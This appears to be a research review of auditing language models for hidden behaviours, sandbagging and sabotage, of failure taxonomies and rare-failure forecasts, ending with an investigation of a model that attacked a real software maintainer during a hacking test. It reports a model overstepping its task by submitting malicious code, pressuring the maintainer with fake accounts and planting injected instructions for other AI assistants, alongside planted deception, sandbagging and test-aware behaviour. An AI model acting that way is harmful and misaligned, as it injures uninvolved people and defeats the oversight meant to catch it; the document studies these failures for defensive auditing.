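The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the best tools. These figures come from the revised paper, for which the researchers retrained some faulty models and repeated every experiment. The original release reported about 37% and just over 50%.

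The best tools needed no access to the audited model's internals. They had a second language model write up to 100 varied inputs at once, then returned all the responses to the investigator. Some inputs supplied the first words of the audited model's answer, some asked it to write the user's message, and some had it continue a text with no chat format. All three differ from the kind of conversation in which the model learned to deny the behaviour.

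The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder concealment method, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger one. On the harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easier models could badly overestimate how well it works.

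White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models. Their most striking success was with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation only when someone discusses specific legislation. The table gives results for the version trained on documents with milder concealment.

| Tool added to conversation | Successes in 16 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
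| Varied inputs, with the answer's first words supplied | 15 |
| Varied inputs, continuing a plain text | 15 |

In the original release, the same comparison gave 88% for the activation oracle and 0% for conversation alone. The sparse autoencoder listed features related to AI governance and regulation, so the investigator knew to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools did at least as well, so even here the investigator didn't need access to the model's internals.

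### A behaviour that depends on who is asking

Another AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. With conversation alone, the investigator rarely discovered this, and none of the white-box tools helped. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour had been planted, when it had a tool that made the model write users' messages. A successful audit went roughly like this:

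1. The tool asks the model for messages from many imaginary users.
2. Because its training conversations featured Anthropic staff, the model writes messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems".
3. The investigator notices the repeated affiliation and tests it, by talking to the model both as an Anthropic researcher and as someone from elsewhere.
4. The model praises the first effusively and answers the second normally.

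Explaining the model's ordinary outputs would not have revealed this, just as explaining an untagged X-ray could not reveal the hospital tag. When the model tells a student that her experiment has too few participants, her affiliation does not affect the answer, so a faithful explanation would not mention Anthropic. An auditor who explained a few hundred random answers could easily miss the rare ones that a user's affiliation does affect.

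Even an answer affected by the implanted behaviour might not reveal it. If the model explains that it praised a proposal for its clarity, the auditor may well believe it, and the cue tests suggest that models often don't mention influences like affiliation. The auditor can expose the behaviour by submitting the same proposal twice and changing only the affiliation, but first has to suspect that affiliation matters. The tool helped by suggesting that possibility.

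### Why good evidence doesn't always lead to the right answer

*AuditBench* also checked each tool's output without an investigator, by having a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judge whether the output pointed to it. Some tools did well on this check but did not improve the investigator's success rate. The paper gives three reasons for this gap.

- The investigator underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue a plain text, it never did. It found certain behaviours in only about 15% of those runs, although the version of the tool that generated many inputs automatically revealed them reliably.
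- Noisy tools distracted it. One tool pushed a model's activations towards honesty, and the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. On the easiest group of models, this tool lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points.
- It failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing in the test answers.

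Better software can fix the first problem, as the automated tools show. The third is harder to fix because the judge that approved the evidence already knew the answer. An overseer reading an explanation of a real model, like the investigator, doesn't know the answer, so a tool's score on this check may be a poor guide to whether it would help the overseer.

A newer approach is to have the model supply the hypothesis. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model report behaviours it has learned. This is a self-explanation of a general tendency, not of one answer. The paper reports better results on AuditBench than any other black-box or white-box method. The add-on also worked on behaviours and training methods that differed from those it was trained on.

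### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Fine-tuning usually changes only a little of what a model learned in its initial training. An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and its base model can therefore narrow the search for an implanted behaviour by comparing the two. Researchers call this model diffing.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to possible next words. For a word v after a text x, the difference is

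Δ(v, x) = ℓ_FT(v, x) − ℓ_B(v, x)

where ℓ_FT is the fine-tuned model's score and ℓ_B is the base model's. They run both models on ordinary web text, list the words with the largest increases at each point, and count which words recur. Suppose a model has learned false facts about baking. After a sentence about football, its score for "cake" might rise from 1 to 3 while the likeliest word scores 12. The model would almost never write "cake" there, but the word would keep appearing on the list.

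In models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. It required no guess about what the biases were and no access to internals beyond the word scores. An AI auditor given the list of words also identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than one that used a comparison of activations.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a method that keeps only the strongest direction of change in the model's weights. The method's results also depended on how the behaviour was implanted. On AuditBench, it did much better than earlier methods with models trained on documents, but hardly improved on the baseline with models trained on conversations.

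Diffing can also miss behaviours that the chosen text doesn't bring out. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examines a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Two methods missed the assumption because it rarely showed in answers to the 1,000 prompts used, though they did find real side effects of the fine-tuning. The problem is worse with backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) scores several diffing methods on models with backdoors, but presents the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

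Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, avoid the need to find the trigger. They train a model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. Their measure is

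R = e_p / e_1

where e_p is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share p of those parameters, and e_1 is the same after training all of them. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours. The auditor still has to guess roughly what the behaviour is, and the researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

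Comparing a model with its base can't reveal a flaw that both share. The comparison is also harder to interpret after broad fine-tuning. A commercial model differs from its base in thousands of intended ways, and an unwanted change could be hard to pick out among them.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. Training on one narrow subject leaves traces throughout a model, as with the word "cake", and Kocher and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider such models unrealistic tests for this reason. A flaw that emerged gradually from varied training might leave no such trace. Planted flaws may also be too hard to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that direct training can produce a behaviour without any written reasoning about it, so auditors can't catch it by reading the chain of thought.

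Planting one flaw can also create others. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs for the faulty AuditBench models wrongly used a user's message as the target answer. These models sometimes finished an answer and then made up the user's reply. The researchers noticed this only when they scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted. So even in an auditing game, where researchers know which flaw they planted, they don't know everything that is wrong with the model.

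*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the side effects of implanting a behaviour can influence which auditing tools appear to work. The researchers trained medical biases into a language model, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, and had an AI auditor examine 163 versions. A tool that reads activations revealed more about racial bias in models that kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about gender bias in models that kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that no simple rule can correct for the damage training does to a model's other abilities.

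The most direct test uses behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names. The agent then edited the prompt, for example by renaming the parameters, and measured over 30 responses whether the behaviour changed. Other agents had to predict the effect of each edit. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in auditing games, but none improved the predictions.

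This is a serious reason not to assume that success in a game will carry over to ordinary models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because predicting the effect of one edit is a different task from discovering a hidden behaviour, and most of the behaviours were simple. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools, including those in Anthropic's published assessments of its models, as only suggestive.

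Kane and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. An openly available Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, and nobody is known to have planted this behaviour. After training on 5% of the trainable parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model. Their method therefore worked on at least one natural flaw, though other researchers had already discovered it.

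### What an audit that finds nothing shows

How much a clean audit should reassure us depends on how often the auditors have caught similar flaws. In an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, a red team trained two models to sandbag (hide their abilities in tests) and gave three harmless models distracting habits such as double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

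Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could use this training to repair a model without learning whether it had been sandbagging.

Anthropic had more success with models that didn't hide what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher using a lighter version of the company's usual pre-release audit correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. It had flagged damning behaviour in individual transcripts of the other two, but the averages and summaries of about 2,100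 conversations obscured it. The researcher found it by reading the worst transcripts, so individual outputs were very important once the automated search had picked them out.

How much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour depends on the audit's catch rate. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit catches 58% of these and never raises a false alarm. Among models that pass, about 4.5% still have one. If the audit catches only 22%, the figure is 8%, close to the original 10%. Repeating the audit may not help much, because the same method tends to miss the same behaviours. Using conversation alone, for example, the AuditBench investigator missed the opposition to AI regulation in 15 of 16 attempts.

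These catch rates apply only to flaws like the planted ones. Treutlein and colleagues warn that their audit might miss sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, or a model that detects the audit and behaves well until the audit ends.

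## Failure taxonomies and statistical forecasts of failure

Developers keep records of the failures they observe in models and agents. Researchers use these records to sort failures into types, find inputs on which errors are common, and forecast how often a failure will occur, without looking inside the model. The results help developers decide whether to release a system and what to monitor. They reveal much less about why a particular failure happened, and they can be badly wrong once the model or its users change.

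### Building a taxonomy

A failure taxonomy is a sorted list of the ways in which a type of system goes wrong. Researchers typically build one like this:

1. Collect traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did, from runs that failed.
2. Read a sample of them and note what went wrong in each.
3. Group similar notes, and write a definition for each group.
4. Have several people label the same traces independently, and measure how far they agree.
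5. Revise the definitions that caused disagreement, then label the remaining traces, usually with a language model.

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, covers systems in which several language-model agents work together. It counts a run as a failure if the system doesn't achieve the task's objective, and it has 14 failure modes in three categories:

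- System design, such as an agent that repeats a step or loses the conversation history.
- Misalignment between agents, such as one that ignores what another told it.
- Task verification, such as inadequate checking of the output.

Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

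Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone would give 50% agreement and two coders agree on 94% of cases, kappa is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88. This kappa is high, but 15 traces is a small sample. Agreement also shows only that coders use the labels in the same way, so two coders can both label a run "inadequate checking" even if no amount of checking would have prevented the failure.

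*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a paper on when agents should consult stronger models, cites the original validation of MAST's automatic labeller, which matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. For its own newer runs, the paper reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label. That rate is probably high enough for counting failures by type, though about one label in eight would still be in dispute.

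Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, compiled a taxonomy of failures in AI agents (*New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). The team started from its own tests, refined the list with other groups in the company, and interviewed outside developers. It separated security failures, such as an attacker changing what an agent is trying to do, from safety failures that harm users or society. It also separated failures that only agents can have from older ones, such as bias, that matter more in agents.

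That first version was largely a set of predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a year of tests on deployed systems confirmed some, disproved others and revealed unexpected failures. The new version adds seven categories. The testers also found that they could get around human approval steps more consistently than any other safeguard.

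One of the new categories is session context contamination, in which input that an attacker introduces early in a long session biases the agent's later steps. Neither the early input nor any later step looks clearly abnormal by itself, so an overseer who asked for an explanation of one step would probably find nothing wrong. Microsoft concludes that detection requires analysing the whole session, which most of the systems it tested couldn't do.

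### How complete a taxonomy is

A small sample of failed runs reveals the common kinds of failure but misses some of the rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 main categories, 11 subcategories and 26 detailed labels, then checked how many of these a smaller sample would have revealed. Fifty runs revealed every category and subcategory, but only 81% of the detailed labels. A sample of 500 revealed 95% of the labels, and 2,000 revealed 99%. The slowest labels to appear included sycophancy, refusal to revise an opinion, and misreading a tool's output.

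A developer who reads 50 failed runs can therefore expect a fair picture of what usually goes wrong. But the percentages compare each sample with a list drawn from the same 3,211 runs, so they don't count a failure as missed if it never occurred in those runs or if the labels don't describe it.

Other kinds of system do produce failures that an existing taxonomy lacks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and keep their information private, whereas MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace. Some of the failure modes in the paper have no counterpart in MAST, and three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other modes have a different meaning in this setting. For example, an agent that shares everything it knows may help the team but breach the confidence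 of the person it works for.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes a failure that fits no single MAST mode, in which agents anchored on a midpoint while seeking consensus. The paper describes it as feasible to predict, from a system's specification, which MAST modes the system is most likely to show. If that holds for other systems, developers could use a taxonomy to choose a design before they have any failures to study.

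A more basic problem is that researchers usually label only the failures. *Ask Your Advisor*, for instance, applies MAST only to failed runs. Suppose an agent ignored a colleague's advice in 60 of 100 failed runs and in 540 of 900 successful ones. The failure rate is then 10% whether or not the agent listened. A developer who saw labels only for the failed runs might take ignored advice for the leading cause of failure and spend a month making the agents listen, without preventing any failures. Researchers need to label a sample of the successful runs too to tell whether a behavior is more common in failures.

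### Finding the step that caused a failure

Labelling a run with a failure mode doesn't identify the mistake that made it fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find that mistake in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to follow from the correction, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, they count the earliest.

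This is effectively an output explanation for an agent's run, and the earliest-error rule affects how it can be used. Suppose an agent copies the wrong figure from a website at step 3, and a second agent approves the result at step 9 without checking it. Correcting either mistake would have saved the run, but under the rule, step 3 counts as the cause. A developer might still be better off fixing the checking, because that could catch many other mistakes.

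Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failure cases from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per case, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested three ways for a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

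| Method | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21% | 12% |
| Whole log at once | 54% | 9% |
| One step at a time | 32% | 14% |
| Repeated halving | 41% | 14% |

The best method identified the agent responsible for the failure about half the time, but the best result for identifying the step where the decisive error occurred was barely above guessing. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive errors. On the one hand-built system, when the model read the whole log, its answer was within five steps of the error 43% of the time, which can still save a person some reading. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, weren't consistently better than GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

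Better models won't remove all of the difficulty, because people also disagree about which mistake mattered most. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that different language models attributed the same failures to different causes, even with identical inputs and definitions. It also notes that runs often finish with a wrong answer and no error message, so an investigator has no obvious place to start.

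The attributions were more useful in total than individually. On the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. Wrong attributions can partly cancel out in a total, as long as they don't all point to the same agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that totals are a better basis for improving a system than single cases. The evidence comes from one system, though, and a judge that always picked the busiest agent might have reached the same answer. A company could reasonably use such totals to decide which component to repair first, but it shouldn't rely on one attribution to tell a customer what went wrong with their order.

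### Searching for groups of inputs with high error rates

Slice discovery is a way to find failure modes in models that classify images or other data. An algorithm takes a model and a set of labelled images, and represents each image by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It groups images that are both alike and often misclassified, so nobody has to specify beforehand which features might cause errors. A person then looks at each group, or slice, and describes it, for instance as stop signs in snow.

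People can make errors when they go from looking at images to describing them, and *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested this step with 15 computer science students. They saw slices of 20 images from a model that detects everyday objects, such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced some of the slices. Others were random samples of the model's errors, for comparison. For each slice, the students described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

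The researchers checked each description by finding other images that matched it. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. Of 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
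| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. A person who used it would still have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

The number of images that fitted a description did not indicate whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. A search for errors can pick the failures out of a group on which the model mostly does well. Suppose a dataset has 400 images of giraffes behind fences, and the model misses 80 of them, the same 20% as for giraffes in general. An algorithm could put 20 of those 80 into one slice, and a person looking at the slice would wrongly conclude that the fences caused the misses.

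People also described the same slice differently. The researchers showed each slice to three participants. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one of broccoli on pizza, and all three disagreed for 30%. Disagreement can still be useful, since a team could test all three descriptions on new images and keep the ones the results support.

A correct description still doesn't explain the errors. The model may miss broccoli on pizza because of the melted cheese, because the pieces are small, or because it has learned to expect broccoli next to other vegetables. An engineer who wants to retrain the model needs to know the cause, because each one calls for different training images.

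### Predicting success on one question

Another approach is to train a second model, called an assessor, to predict whether the first will succeed on a given question. Average accuracy is little help with this because a score of, for example, 79.8% on a mathematics test gives the same prediction for the easiest question as for the hardest.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates every question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't require the ability, to 5 and above. For example, one classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Two of the scales measure how unusual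 a question is and how much material it contains. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get multiple-choice questions right by luck.

The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, and ran 15 language models on all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In the researchers' example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

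They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to turn a question's 19 ratings into a probability that the model succeeds. Such predictions can be judged on two separate qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well they separate successes from failures. The usual measure is the same ranking score used for the predictions from model internals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match how often the model succeeds. When a calibrated assessor predicts an 80% chance of success, the model succeeds about 80% of the time.

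Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. An assessor that predicts 70% for every question has perfect calibration but a discrimination of only 0.5. A second assessor predicts 60% whenever the model will be right and 50% whenever it will be wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is poor. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual rates, which here is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43.

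Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others, one using embeddings of the question's text and one made by fine-tuning a language model. The table lists discrimination first and calibration error second, both averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions | Ability scales | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
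| From tasks not used in training | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| From benchmarks not used in training | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar questions, the fine-tuned assessor was as good as the scales at separating successes from failures. On new benchmarks, the scales did clearly better, probably because a rating for logical reasoning means the same thing in any test, while an assessor that reads the text can come to depend on the wording of particular tests. Training with the scales also took only 4 seconds for each model, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned assessor.

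Microsoft's *ADeLe*, written after the work appeared in *Nature*, describes the results as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The 88% may be GPT-4o's discrimination score of 0.88 on familiar questions, which doesn't measure the share of predictions that were right.

On new benchmarks, the forecasts' discrimination fell most for the reasoning models, dropping from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training questions, which included too few very hard ones, leaving too few failures to learn from, and missed some combinations of demands. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so they would fail even fewer of these questions.

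With a discrimination of 0.75, a failure would outrank a success one time in four, so the predictions would often mislead an overseer deciding whether to accept one answer to an unfamiliar kind of question. The low calibration error is more useful to someone deciding whether to give the model a whole batch of work, because the predicted success rate is usually close to the real one. However, the scales measure ability, and a very able model can still do something harmful. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for values and tendencies.

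Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to giving reasons, because it identifies the ability that a question demanded too much of. Zhou and colleagues call this causal explanation. That seems too strong, because the scales are moderately correlated. A question that demands a lot of logical reasoning often demands a lot of other abilities too, so comparing two profiles can single out the wrong ability. A better test would be to rewrite the question so that it needs less logical reasoning but the same amount of everything else, then see whether the model succeeds.

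### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows 300 harmful answers in 100,000 queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query. A model can answer the same query in different ways, so they measure the probability that its answer will be harmful rather than recording whether one answer was. This probability, which they call the query's elicitation probability, can be well above zero even if the model almost always refuses the query.

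Their forecast works like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by computing how likely the model is to write a particular harmful one.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Higher probabilities give higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high: log(1/n) = aψ + b. Here 1/n is that share, and a and b are constants.
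4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives this line. The line means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

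In one example, Jones and colleagues use 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 100,000. They look at how p grows from the top 1% of test queries to the top 0.1%, and extend the trend to the top 0.001%. The probabilities below are invented, and the last two rows are forecasts.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
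| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 2.56 | about 1 in 360 |

Going from 100 queries to 1,000 reduces −log₁₀ p by a fifth, from 5 to 4, so each further tenfold increase reduces it by another fifth, to 3.2 at 10,000 queries and 2.56 at 100,000. A tester who saw no harmful answer in 1,000 attempts could therefore expect at least one of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about once in every 360 times it is tried.

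A harmful answer can also become likely over many queries even if no single query is especially risky. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer from n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for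 the new method. A developer who underestimates the risk may release an unsafe model.

Those tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But this version takes a lot of compute, since 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries is a million answers.

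Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 sets of instructions for jobs in sales, medicine and other fields, and had it answer multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Forecasts are most needed when no instructions in the small test make the misaligned choice the more likely one. In those cases, their forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve forecast. The advantage is modest, and they warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

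This kind of forecast helps a developer decide whether to release a model, because it estimates how often something will go wrong at the scale of real use. It doesn't identify what the dangerous queries have in common or why the model answers them. The ten queries that produced the line are a good place to start looking for an explanation. If seven of them are written as if by a chemistry teacher, the developer can write new queries of that type and measure whether the model is unusually likely to answer them.

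### New versions and models that recognise tests

When a developer replaces a model, the labels in a failure taxonomy still make sense, but the counts may no longer hold. *MAESTRO* found that different models failed in characteristic ways within multi-agent systems, so a developer who changes models should expect a different mix of failures. An engineer can treat a slice where the old model failed, such as broccoli on pizza, as a hypothesis about the new model and test it quickly with the images already collected.

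Ability scales transfer unusually well to new models, because the questions' ratings stay the same whichever model answers them. A new model still has to answer questions, but not necessarily all 16,108. Zhou and colleagues obtained nearly the same profiles from a much smaller selection, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose smaller test sets. A developer using the forecasts by Jones and colleagues has to start again with each new model, since every elicitation probability may have changed, but can rerun the old version's worst queries first.

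Like the bounds from random testing, all these methods assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this. They also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries.

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test breaks the assumption even if the queries are identical. This is a reasonable worry because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests until researchers suppressed its recognition of them. Suppose the invented model in the table above behaves better during testing, and that −log₁₀ p is half as large for every query in real use. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about 1 time in 19 instead of 1 in 360. Testing more queries wouldn't reveal the mistake and would make the developer more confident in the wrong line.

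Sandbagging misleads an assessor in the opposite direction. If a model deliberately fails hard chemistry questions, its profile shows low ability in natural science, and the assessor predicts failure on questions the model could answer. The predictions would look accurate as long as the model kept failing on purpose, because the assessor learned from those deliberate failures. An overseer who relied on the profile to rule out a dangerous ability would have no warning that the model had it.

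Records of real use avoid part of this problem. A taxonomy built from them covers failures that occurred outside testing, though only those that somebody noticed. For forecasts, Jones and colleagues similarly propose measuring elicitation probabilities on users' actual queries, tracking the highest, and estimating how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would also show whether the line fitted before release still holds. But these measurements can inform the decision to release only if the developer first tries the model with a small group of real users, and the rarest failures may not appear until many more people use it.

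## Investigations of real incidents

When a model attacks someone outside a test, investigators first reconstruct what it did and what information it had at the time, to explain that one event. They then put the model back in the same situation many times, varying the circumstances. These replays can identify a failure mode by showing what drives the behaviour, under what conditions it occurs, and how often.

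Investigators had several chances to do this in 2026, when models from at least four companies attacked real targets during tests of their hacking ability.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

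In the worst run, the model searched a public code-hosting site for projects related to the exercise's theme and chose one that a real person maintained. It submitted a malicious change to the project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which tampers with software to reach its users. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

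The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, but Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas" and wrote that they were simulated. The transcript fits at least two explanations. The model may have attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise, or it may have decided to attack first and then reasoned its way to whatever belief let it continue. Labelling real targets more clearly would fix only the first problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, a week after the discovery, AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

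### How the replays worked

AISI published its answer in October. The method of Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, relies on compaction. A long run doesn't fit into the text a model can process at once, so the model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. Investigators can edit the summary and see what the model does next:

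1. Stop the transcript just before Mythos 5 submits the malicious change, and generate a summary.
2. Replace misleading words in the summary with neutral ones, such as "personas" with "people".
3. Add up to 16 clarifications which suggest or state that the maintainer is a real person unrelated to the exercise. One pointed out that the project had turned up only through a keyword search, and another that the attack would have consequences for real people.
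4. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second language model makes up realistic responses to its commands, so nothing reaches the internet.
5. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They counted the attack as continuing if the model carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

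### What changed the model's behaviour

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the true rate at which it continues in that situation is very probably above 89%.

If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have reduced the number of attacks. But the corrections may have changed only the model's answers to questions, while the copy that continued the task still treated the maintainer as simulated. There is some evidence for this. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned the model after every turn, and it called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the attack went on. Nothing it had found justified the change. Another model judged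 that the results of its commands counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 replays, and in favour of one in a single replay. So a lack of information almost certainly didn't cause the attack, but it remains unclear whether the model "knew" in any useful sense that its target was real while it was attacking.

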